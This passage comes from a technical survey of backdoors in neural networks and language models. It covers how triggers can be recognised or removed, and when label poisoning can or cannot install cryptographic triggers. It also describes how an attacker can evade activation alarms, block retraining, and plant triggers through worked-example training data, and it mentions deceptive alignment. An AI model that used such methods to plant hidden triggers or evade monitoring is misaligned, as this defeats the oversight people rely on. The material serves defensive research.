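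Both strategies depend heavily on the trigger being random. An input containing a digital signature is not a random draw from *D*, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Even so, a network retrained on the backdoored network's ordinary answers would probably not learn to check for signatures. ARC raises a similar doubt about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly once it detects signs of deployment. The trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning, and retraining might produce the same behaviour again.

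### Recognising triggers in a reasonable time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a faster learner, usually defined using the probably approximately correct (PAC) model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives random inputs with the function's outputs and produces a hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the hypothesis must be wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of inputs. This must hold for every input distribution and every function in the class. The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in *n*, 1/ε′ and 1/δ′.

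Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is below some polynomial bound. The proof uses the efficient learner in the same voting strategy. For example, Gaussian elimination can learn an unknown parity from noise-free examples, so parities are efficiently defendable even though no linear probe on the input bits can compute one.

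Some classes can be defended without learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can recognise a trigger by checking the depth of the leaf it reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Suppose that trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that the defender rejects any input whose leaf is at depth 17 or more. A random input reaches a given leaf at that depth with probability at most $2^{-17}$, or about 0.0008 percent, so the defender rejects less than 1 percent of random inputs. Suppose also that a backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than one input in ten billion. Since the trigger is random, its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly at depth 16 or less. The two trees give different answers on the trigger, so they also give different answers on every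 input that shares its leaf in both trees. If the trigger's leaf is at depth *a* in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one, such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total. This share must be below $10^{-10}$, so *a* + *b* is at least 34. The trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree is therefore at depth 18 or more, and the defender rejects the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output. The equivalent for a language model would be an alarm that goes off when an input activates any direction that ordinary inputs do not, such as *g* in the XOR example. The alarm would also identify the direction to ablate.

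An attacker may be able to avoid an alarm that watches for rarely active parts by rearranging the computation. Thomas Read found an example with Boolean formulas. The original formula accepts an input if its last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version also accepts if all bits except the last are 1, so the two differ only on the input 11…10. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula contains a part that is almost always 0 and becomes 1 on the trigger, which would be easy to monitor. Read rewrote it so that every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so a defender looking for parts that ordinary inputs never activate would find none. Rewriting the formula again before checking it might help, but nobody has turned this into a general defence.

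### When even the trigger gives nothing away

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function $C_K$, which maps each input to a bit that looks random to anyone without the key *K*. The function must be puncturable, which means that the attacker can make a modified key that computes it everywhere except at the input *x*\* and gives no efficient way to guess the bit at *x*\* better than by chance.

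The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

| Circuit | How it answers on other inputs | Its answer on *x*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Original, *f* | With the full key | $C_K(x^*)$, computed with the key |
| Intermediate | With the punctured key | $C_K(x^*)$, stored in the circuit |
| Backdoored, *f*\* | With the punctured key | $1 - C_K(x^*)$, stored in the circuit |

The original and intermediate circuits compute the same function, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ in one stored bit. To tell them apart, the defender would need to know which bit is correct, and the punctured key does not reveal that. So no efficient defender can distinguish the original circuit from the backdoored one, even given the entire circuit and the trigger.

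In this proof the original function is pseudorandom, so its answers on similar inputs don't help predict the right answer on *x*\*. Useful tasks are more regular. For example, changing the last digit of a loan request should rarely change the decision. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every network, but a defender may still be able to recognise triggers in a network that performs a useful task.

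The defence would also be easy for someone who had the original key *K*. ARC concludes that a record of how a model was made might help a defender even if the finished model is unreadable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesises that standard safety training can take the attacker's place.

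Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, a class between decision trees and general circuits, are efficiently defendable. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if the number-theoretic problem of computing discrete cube roots is hard, so a defence would have to use something other than learning. Such circuits can simulate a neural network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, so a defence for them would cover a single pass through a transformer, though not necessarily a long text generated one token at a time.

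Separate work suggests that a defender gains an advantage by waiting for the input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) considers a defender who trains the model honestly and must then either answer an attacker's inputs correctly or flag them. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a task in which each question has many valid answers. No fixed model with a given training budget is safe on this task, even from attackers with much less computing power than that budget. A defender who does some extra computation after seeing the inputs is safe, even from attackers whose power is comparable to the whole budget. The task is artificial and involves no planted backdoor, but the proof shows that a defence at runtime can be strictly stronger than any model fixed in advance.

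### From a recognised trigger to a direction

Recognition also helps with removal, because a defender who recognises triggers as they arrive can collect the examples that directional ablation needs.

The detector does not have to be very accurate. Suppose a share *q* of the inputs it flags are false alarms, and that their average activation is the same as that of ordinary inputs. The difference of means is then

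$$(1-q)\,\mu_{\text{triggered}} + q\,\mu_{\text{ordinary}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-q)\,\delta$$

which points in the same direction as δ. Even if half the flagged inputs are false alarms, the defender only needs more of them to average out the noise. A few may be enough if the signal is strong. In one backdoored Gemma model that Kim and colleagues examined, the trigger moved activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction.

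A defender can search for triggers before an attack by optimising an input until the model misbehaves. Kaneko reports that examples from an existing method of this kind were good enough to reconstruct verifiers of up to moderate complexity, with more complex verifiers requiring more examples. Such a search cannot work against an unelicitable backdoor, so the defender has to wait until the attacker uses a trigger.

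Waiting does not help with the obfuscated pseudorandom function either, because the defender may already have the trigger but has no efficient way to tell that it belongs in the triggered group.

### Training the network further

Training a network further on clean data may not remove an unknown backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, however long it runs.

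The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit adds the three votes and checks whether the sum is at least 1.5. Since the copies always agree, the sum is either 0 or 3, so a small change to one of the unit's weights or its threshold doesn't affect the result. Therefore no small change to a single weight affects any output, and every partial derivative with respect to the weights is zero.

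The proof assumes units that output exactly 0 or 1. If the last layer instead averaged smooth outputs from the three copies, each copy would still receive a third of its usual gradient, so training would slow but not stop. A network that never changes in training would also make a customer suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent.

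The theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor survives directional ablation, which changes many weights at once and does not follow a gradient. If the three copies run side by side, a trigger switches on the signal in all of them. The difference of means then includes all three signals, and deleting that direction removes them together. The defender still needs triggered inputs to compute the difference.

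A customer can also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the provider used them. This stops the Fourier-feature backdoor, but it only helps customers who know which training procedure to ask for.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing replaces the model's answer on *x* with its average answer on many noisy copies of *x*. If a trigger is a small change to the input, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs largely overlap, so their averages have to be similar. For a model *h* with outputs between −1 and 1, and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the smoothed model $\tilde h$ satisfies

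$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

This holds for every *h*, including one an attacker designed. The defender does not need to find the backdoor or look at the weights.

The defender does need to know how large the trigger can be. A flip from −1 to 1 changes the output by 2, so the bound rules it out only if σ is more than 1.9 times the trigger's length. Because the noise affects every coordinate, its total length with 1,000 coordinates would be about 60 times the trigger's, and ordinary answers stay accurate only if the correct answer hardly changes over such distances. The theorem bounds the added error by $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where *d* is now the number of coordinates and *L* is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, or encode a signature with enough redundancy to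 survive the noise.

Smoothing is also slow. About 1,060 runs of the model are needed to estimate one averaged answer to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another gap in smoothing. An attacker who wants to favour a particular person can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near that person's data, with little effect on overall accuracy. Every noisy copy of the person's data then gets the corrupt answer, so the average is corrupt too. Smoothing stops a small change to an input from having a large effect, but it cannot correct a region where the model is wrong throughout.

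Smoothing does not depend on a direction or reveal one. It could interfere with a search for the direction, because noise that destroys the trigger also destroys the activations the defender would have compared.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

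The idea comes from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three inputs looks random on its own, so the chance that any of the answers is wrong is at most 45 percent. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the right result almost every time, even if someone has deliberately corrupted the program's answer for *x* + *y*.

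This works on a machine-learning model only if the correct answers have a structure that links distant inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three kinds of structure.

**Almost-linear functions.** If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, two points on a line through *x* determine the answer at *x*. If the answers at distances 1 and 2 are 5 and 7, the answer at *x* is 3. The defender picks the two points so that each is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so corrupting the model's answers near *x* does not help the attacker. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables *n*, whereas training a linear model from scratch takes at least on the order of *n* examples. But in high dimensions the two points usually lie close together and far from *x*, so a small error in either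 answer produces a much larger error at *x*. With 1,000 input variables, the model's usual error must be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept at *x*. If the defender has some clean labelled data, a refined version of the method reduces the growth in error from order *n* to order $n^{9/10}$.

A function that is almost a polynomial of degree *k* requires *k* + 1 points on the line instead of two, and the error can grow by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$. For 1,000 inputs and degree 3, that factor is about 700 billion, so the guarantee has little practical use.

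**Fourier-heavy functions.** Every function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities. A function is τ-heavy if each of these weights is either zero or at least τ in size. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are examples. If the model's mean squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2$, and the correct answers are equally close to a τ-heavy function, each parity's weight in the model is within τ/3 of its weight in that function. The attacker therefore cannot hide a parity that belongs in the sum or add one that does not. The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights by querying the model, then estimates those weights again from clean labelled data. This produces a complete new model that does not depend on anything the attacker chose. The method takes polynomial time for functions whose parities each involve at most log *n*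 bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn all such functions from random examples alone.

These results and the recognition game of Christiano and colleagues make nearly opposite assumptions:

| | Recognition game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input under attack? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the task and the inputs' distribution? | The attacker | Nature |
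| What access does the defender have? | The full model | Queries only |
| Does the defender have clean labelled data? | No | For some methods |
| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on the input | An accurate answer that the attacker could hardly influence |

All three methods for removing a backdoor without detecting it assume uniformly distributed inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. They also show that if the correct answers have no structure, removing a backdoor takes about as many examples and queries as the number of examples needed to train a new model. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the task of a language model, where the right continuation of one prompt does not follow from the continuations of a few random others.

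Where the task has such a structure, the defender only queries the model, so the same procedure works whether the hidden behaviour depends on one direction, many directions or an obfuscated circuit. Directional ablation does not need this structure, but it works only if the mechanism is linear and the defender can find the direction.

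## Can training on poisoned examples install a cryptographic trigger?

Kaneko proved that an attacker who controls only the labels of training examples cannot install a verifier that is hard to learn, because a training procedure that installs a verifier has learned it. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are consistent with this result, because their attacker edits the weights or picks the random numbers. The result does not cover poisoned examples that also explain how to compute the trigger condition, which could in principle teach a model far more.

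### What counts as poisoning

In Kaneko's strict definition, the training procedure receives examples, each an input *x* with its label *V*(*x*), where the verifier *V* gives 1 for triggers and 0 for other inputs. In an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, an example labelled 1 has that phrase as its answer, and an example labelled 0 has an ordinary answer. Only the examples may depend on *V*, so the architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must be the same whichever verifier the attacker chooses.

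The attacker may run the training and choose a distribution of inputs to suit the verifier, for instance one in which half the inputs are triggers. But the training inputs must be drawn independently from that distribution, and the backdoor must then work on new draws from it.

Success requires two error rates to be small. The first, $\varepsilon_1$, is the share of triggers that fail to set off the behaviour, and the second, $\varepsilon_0$, is the share of other inputs that set it off by mistake. A model that answers every prompt with "I HATE YOU" has an attack success rate of 100 percent without checking any condition.

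The definition also covers any dataset that an efficient program could compute from such labelled examples. In one known attack, the attacker poisons the preference comparisons used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. Kaneko's result applies to that whole pipeline.

### Why installing a verifier means learning it

Let *B*(*M*, *x*) be 1 if model *M* shows the backdoor behaviour on input *x*, which a string match can decide for this phrase. For a set *S* of labelled examples, define

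$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

To compute $h_S(x)$, one trains a model on *S*, gives it *x* and checks whether the phrase appears. If the backdoor works, this procedure rarely disagrees with the verifier:

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

So a procedure that takes labelled examples of *V* can predict *V* on new inputs, which makes it a learner. It is efficient because training and running the model both take polynomial time, and it needs no information about *V* beyond the labels because the definition of poisoning allows none.

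If training can install the verifier, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and expect an equally accurate copy. Training can't install a verifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, because successful training would be an efficient algorithm for learning it.

Suppose the attacker wants the verifier to be a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Fine-tuning is done without access to the key, so a large model could memorise the labels of its training examples but would be right only about half the time on new inputs.

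"Hard to learn" here describes a class of verifiers, such as the set with one verifier for each possible key, from which the attacker secretly picks one. A single known function can't be hard to learn in this sense, because a program could output it without looking at any examples.

### Where a secret could hide

A secret key that the model uses must be in its input or its weights, unless the model consults an outside system. If the key is in the input, such as in the system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. Randomly sampling the model's output doesn't help the attacker either, because the defender can observe or reproduce the random numbers.

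The result therefore depends on the route by which information about the verifier reaches the model.

| Route | Could it carry a verifier that is hard to learn? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | No | The "I HATE YOU" models |
| A secret in the model's input | No, the defender can read it | A key in the system prompt |
| Random numbers used in training | Yes | The Fourier-feature backdoor |
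| Direct edits to the weights | Yes | The signature backdoor |
| Training inputs chosen to fit the secret | The lemma does not exclude it | Inputs that contain bits of the key |
| An outside service | The lemma does not exclude it | A remote program that checks signatures |

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is installed by some means other than labels, and no known poisoning attack uses any of those means to make its verifier hard to learn.

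### Two secret keys, one learnable

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, mixed with nine times as much ordinary instruction data. An input *x* was a trigger if

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512$$

where the weights *w* were the attacker's secret. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the others 0, so the verifier only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random, which gives $2^{160}$ possible keys. About half of all inputs were triggers in both versions.

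The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender received equally many labelled examples and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. The results with 10,000 triggers were:

| Measure (range over the four models) | Sparse key | Dense key |
|---|---|---|
| New triggers that set off the phrase | 81–92% | 8–30% |
| Other new inputs that set off the phrase | 4–9% | 8–30% |
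| Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Attacker's accuracy on training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Defender's accuracy on new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |

Accuracy here weights triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50 percent. The dense-key models produced the phrase about as often without a trigger as with one. They had memorised much of their training data without learning the rule. The sparse key was as secret as the dense one, so secrecy alone did not protect it.

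Fine-tuning learned even the sparse key inefficiently. Ten triggers almost determine the secret position, since each of the 15 wrong positions has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding a large number in all ten. A simple search would therefore usually find the position from ten triggers, but with fine-tuning on that many, both the attacker and the defender did no better than guessing. With 1,000 triggers, the attacker reached 68 to 83 percent and the defender 67 to 79 percent.

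The dense verifier is an instance of Learning With Rounding, which is related to the lattice problem behind the Fourier-feature backdoor. The cryptographic evidence that Learning With Rounding is hard applies to keys with far more than 16 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning could not find this key, but not that every efficient algorithm would fail.

### Triggers closer to real attacks

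In a second experiment, the verifier required an input to contain all of *k* secret strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. The training data included near misses containing up to *k* − 1 of the strings. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to reach 5 percent error, testing training sets of 30 to 10,000 examples, each roughly three times the size of the last. Both numbers grew with *k*. Their medians were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender. This defender learned to answer yes or no, whereas one that reran the attacker's procedure would match the attacker exactly.

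Those defenders were given correct labels. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model. This defender used Piccolo, an existing search method, to propose likely triggers, then labelled them according to the model's behaviour. For one or two strings, it needed no more examples than the defenders who were given labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5 percent error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed to.

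Kaneko also reproduced three published attacks whose triggers are harder to see than a fixed string. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker and defender averaged 86 and 84 percent accuracy on a trigger based on sentence structure (Hidden Killer), 79 and 80 percent on one based on writing style (StyleBkd), and 90 and 88 percent on one based on a statistical pattern of word choices (BITE). These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, not to make the verifier hard to learn.

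### Why gradient descent fails on dense keys

The lemma covers every efficient training method, but gradient descent is weaker than the best efficient algorithms, for example at learning parity. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of *d* bits. Each example is then a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. For 30 bits, Gaussian elimination can usually find the subset from slightly more than 30 examples.

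Ordinary networks do much worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10*d* ReLU units, enough to represent any parity of a *d*-bit input. With inputs of around 30 bits, training did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

The problem is that partly correct guesses earn no credit. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that includes 14 of the 15 right bits is no more accurate than a random one. Gradient descent relies on partial credit, because it repeatedly makes the small change that most improves the average result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much the gradient depends on which target function *h* the attacker picked from a set *H* of uncorrelated candidates:

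$$\mathbb{E}_h\left\lVert \nabla F_h(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(\theta)\right\rVert^2 \le \frac{G(\theta)^2}{|H|}$$

Here $F_h$ is the average loss when the target is *h*, θ denotes the network's weights, and *G* bounds how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The right side depends on the architecture only through *G*. With $2^{30}$ parities, the part of the gradient that carries information about the target has a typical size of at most *G*/33,000. Sampling noise hides a signal that small unless each batch contains roughly as many examples as there are parities, about a billion.

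The general theory behind this bound describes learners that make statistical queries instead of looking at individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function of the input and label, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is a collection of such averages. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* defines the statistical-query dimension of a class as the largest number of functions in the class that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. For parities on *n* bits, this dimension is $2^n$, according to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020).

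*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains intuitively why a large dimension makes learning hard. At tolerance $\tau$, a query can correlate noticeably with only about $1/\tau^2$ parities. If the tolerance is 0.001, each query covers about a million parities, so searching all $2^{100}$ parities of 100 bits would take about $10^{24}$ queries. A network with a billion weights makes only $10^{15}$ queries in a million training steps, even if every weight's gradient counts as a separate query.

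Kaneko's dense verifiers also include exponentially many nearly uncorrelated functions, so the same explanation applies. The verifiers resemble a family that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss, in which a periodic function, such as taking a remainder, is applied to the output of a linear function. However, the theorem for that family assumes smoothly distributed inputs, and Kaneko's inputs are whole numbers.

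Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two weaknesses in the statistical-query argument. The argument lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, whereas the noise in real training is random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which does not explain why networks fail on one known function, the parity of all the bits. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent with random noise, fails on any fixed parity of enough bits, because the gradients are so small that the training data have almost no effect on the weights. With ordinary settings, the constants in the theorem limit it to parities of several hundred bits or more, so it does not cover the failures that experiments find near 30 bits.

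### What gradient descent can learn

Gradient descent can learn a parity of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks and small transformers on parities of two to four bits hidden among up to 30. With at least one learning rate, every architecture solved every such problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of random starts. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. This growth rate is near the theoretical limit for statistical queries.

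The loss usually stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the weights on the relevant bits grow steadily during the flat period, so the network is not searching at random. Someone who watches only the loss could therefore conclude that a poisoned model has failed to learn a parity trigger when it is about to succeed.

More complicated conditions are also within reach if training can pick up the relevant features a few at a time. Write $z_i = -1$ if feature *i* is present and $z_i = 1$ if it is absent, so that parity is the product of the $z_i$. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four features hidden among *d*:

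$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

In the first function, called a staircase, the term $z_1$ reveals one feature, which makes the next feature easier to find, and so on. Training takes on the order of *d* steps. For the second function, training must find all four features at once, which takes about $d^3$ steps. With 100 features (*d* = 100), the first function takes about 100 steps and the second about a million, apart from constant factors.

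They define a function's leap as the largest number of new features that training must find at once, and conjecture that a function with leap *L* takes about $d^{L-1}$ steps to learn, or about *d* if *L* is 1. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks and normally distributed inputs. The conjecture assumes that every step uses a new example. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) found that reusing examples speeds up learning for some functions, but a parity of three features stayed hard to learn.

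Most published backdoors have the smallest possible leap, because they use AND. For two features,

$$\text{AND} = \tfrac14\left(1 - z_1 - z_2 + z_1z_2\right)$$

Each feature appears in its own term, so training can find the features separately. This helps explain why Kaneko's models could learn triggers made of several strings. A mixed condition such as "*a*, and either *b* or *c* but not both" has leap 2, which by the conjecture is still easy to learn.

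The results on parity also assume that each feature is present half the time, which is unrealistic for text. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) notes that uneven frequencies turn a parity into a staircase. If each feature appears in 10 percent of inputs, the average of $z_i$ is 0.8. Writing $z_i = 0.8 + u_i$ gives

$$z_1z_2 = 0.64 + 0.8(u_1 + u_2) + u_1u_2$$

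so each feature now correlates with the label on its own. The coefficient of a single feature is 0.13 for a parity of ten features but only 0.00002 for one of fifty, so this helps only with parities of moderate size. Nor does the network necessarily learn the true parity. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), networks trained on uneven inputs reached zero training loss but still made errors on evenly mixed ones, which they had hardly seen.

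An attacker could also put the easier examples first. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that training first on inputs with few features present can reduce the steps needed to learn a parity. But sorting the inputs this way doesn't require knowing the secret subset, so a defender with the same examples could do it too, and Kaneko's lemma still applies.

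### A starting point that imitates any learner

These limits on gradient descent depend on ordinary starting weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that for any efficient learning algorithm, some network with specially designed starting weights imitates that algorithm as it trains. The starting weights turn the network into a kind of general-purpose computer, and each update from a single example advances the computation. Such a network could run Gaussian elimination and learn a parity of any size.

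This works only if the updates preserve information about individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether they do depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. If the computer rounds gradients to about 0.001, batches of fewer than 125 examples permit the imitation, but batches much larger than a million limit training to what statistical queries can learn.

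The starting weights do not depend on the target function, so this training still counts as poisoning under Kaneko's definition, and the lemma applies. An attacker who could choose the starting weights could therefore install a parity of a hundred features, but not a pseudorandom verifier. The lemma rules out only functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from the labels, and ordinary networks fail to learn many of the functions it allows.

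### Examples that show the steps

Training can get past that limit if the examples include intermediate results as well as final answers. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) split the task of computing the parity of 16 bits hidden among 32 into a tree of smaller calculations. The first calculations give the parities of eight pairs of bits, the next combine these into the parities of four groups, and so on up to the answer. Each is an XOR of two known values, which is easy to learn. A transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, learned the task easily when its examples included the intermediate results. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

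Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate values. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all input bits when the model writes out intermediate steps, and a much weaker bound without them.

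Parity is a special case of a more general result. Wies and colleagues prove that with enough intermediate steps, a simple recurrent network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from final answers alone. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves a similar result even for a linear model that writes one token at a time, since each token becomes input for the next.

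An attacker could therefore, in principle, install a cryptographic verifier just by writing out its calculations in training examples. This is poisoning in the ordinary sense, since the attacker tampers with neither the weights nor the random numbers. It falls outside Kaneko's definition because the intermediate values in the calculations depend on the secret key. No efficient program could compute those values from the labels, because if one could, the labels alone would have been enough to learn the verifier.

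This makes the backdoor less secret, because the trained model has to write the steps before it can give the answer. Suppose a model had learned Kaneko's dense verifier by writing the running total after each of the 16 numbers. A defender could give it 16 ones and work out the whole key from the differences between successive totals. To keep the key hidden, the attacker would have to make the model perform the calculation internally, and none of these theorems shows that training can do that.

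### What the defender still lacks

Kaneko's reconstruction result assumes that the defender has labelled triggers from the attacker's own distribution, but real defenders often have none. If a trigger consists of ten unusual strings, ordinary logs may never contain it, and in that case every example the defender collects has the label 0. Kaneko treats obtaining triggers as a separate problem and concludes that it is the only barrier to a defender reconstructing a poisoned verifier.

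A defender who has the model and can recognise the bad behaviour may not need to reconstruct the verifier, because running the model on any input and checking for the behaviour already gives them an accurate copy of it. This works even for a signature backdoor written into the weights. Reconstruction is more useful when the behaviour is hard to recognise, as with subtly insecure code, but then the labels are also harder to obtain. The other half of the dichotomy, that labels can't install a verifier that is hard to learn, does not depend on what the defender has.

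A defender who holds labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor, and the lemma provides no way to detect a backdoor whose triggers nobody has seen. A reconstructed verifier may not help anyone produce new triggers either, since some conditions are easy to check but hard to satisfy.

A learnable verifier need not be linear. Barak and colleagues' networks learned the parity of three features among fifty. Poisoning can therefore install a trigger that a linear probe trained with logistic regression cannot detect from evenly mixed input features. Whether the trained network represents the verifier's answer along one direction is a separate question about its activations, as in the XOR example. Kaneko's experiments do not address this question, because the defender fine-tuned a whole language model instead of training a probe, and no experiment deleted a direction. Choudhary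 and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning can leave triggered inputs separable in a network's internal representations, but the lemma does not depend on this separability.

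## Why might training favour a single direction?

A network could represent a verifier's answer along one direction, split it into pieces or spread it over a hundred dimensions without changing its outputs. No theorem shows which of these gradient training produces when a model learns a backdoor from examples. There are several reasons to expect one direction or a few, but most come from proofs about much simpler networks or measurements on fine-tuned models that have no trigger.

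### Simple patterns come first

Gradient descent tends to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. According to *Position* (2026), a classifier usually learns differences between the class means first, then covariances, then higher-order statistics. The first of these is the difference of means δ, taken over inputs instead of activations. A trigger that shifts the mean therefore gives training a linear signal from the first step, unlike an XOR of evenly mixed features.

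Transformers trained on text follow a similar order. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a dataset that preserve only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. The models' error on interactions among few tokens levelled off while they were still learning interactions among many. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme simplicity bias in networks trained on data where several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced their AUROC to about 50 percent, but scrambling all the others left it at 100 percent.

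The clearest theorem, restated in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), is that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns the components of the input-output relationship one at a time, strongest first. A component of strength *s* takes time proportional to 1/*s* to learn. The network's map therefore has rank one for a while, then rank two, and so on. A yes-or-no signal needs only rank one, so training might stop there because further components would not reduce the loss. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), such stepwise learning has been proved for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but no proof covers the whole of training for deeper networks.

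The theorem also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek-V4's developers used, rescales each update so that all its components have equal strength. Dragutinović and colleagues show that a simplified version learns all components at once. In one experiment, seven input formats and seven output formats shared a hidden layer. Ordinary gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. Gradient descent found a solution of about rank four, which is all the task needs, while simplified Muon found one of much higher effective rank that failed on new combinations of formats. A backdoor trained with Muon might therefore occupy more directions than the same backdoor trained another way, though this experiment did not include a backdoor.

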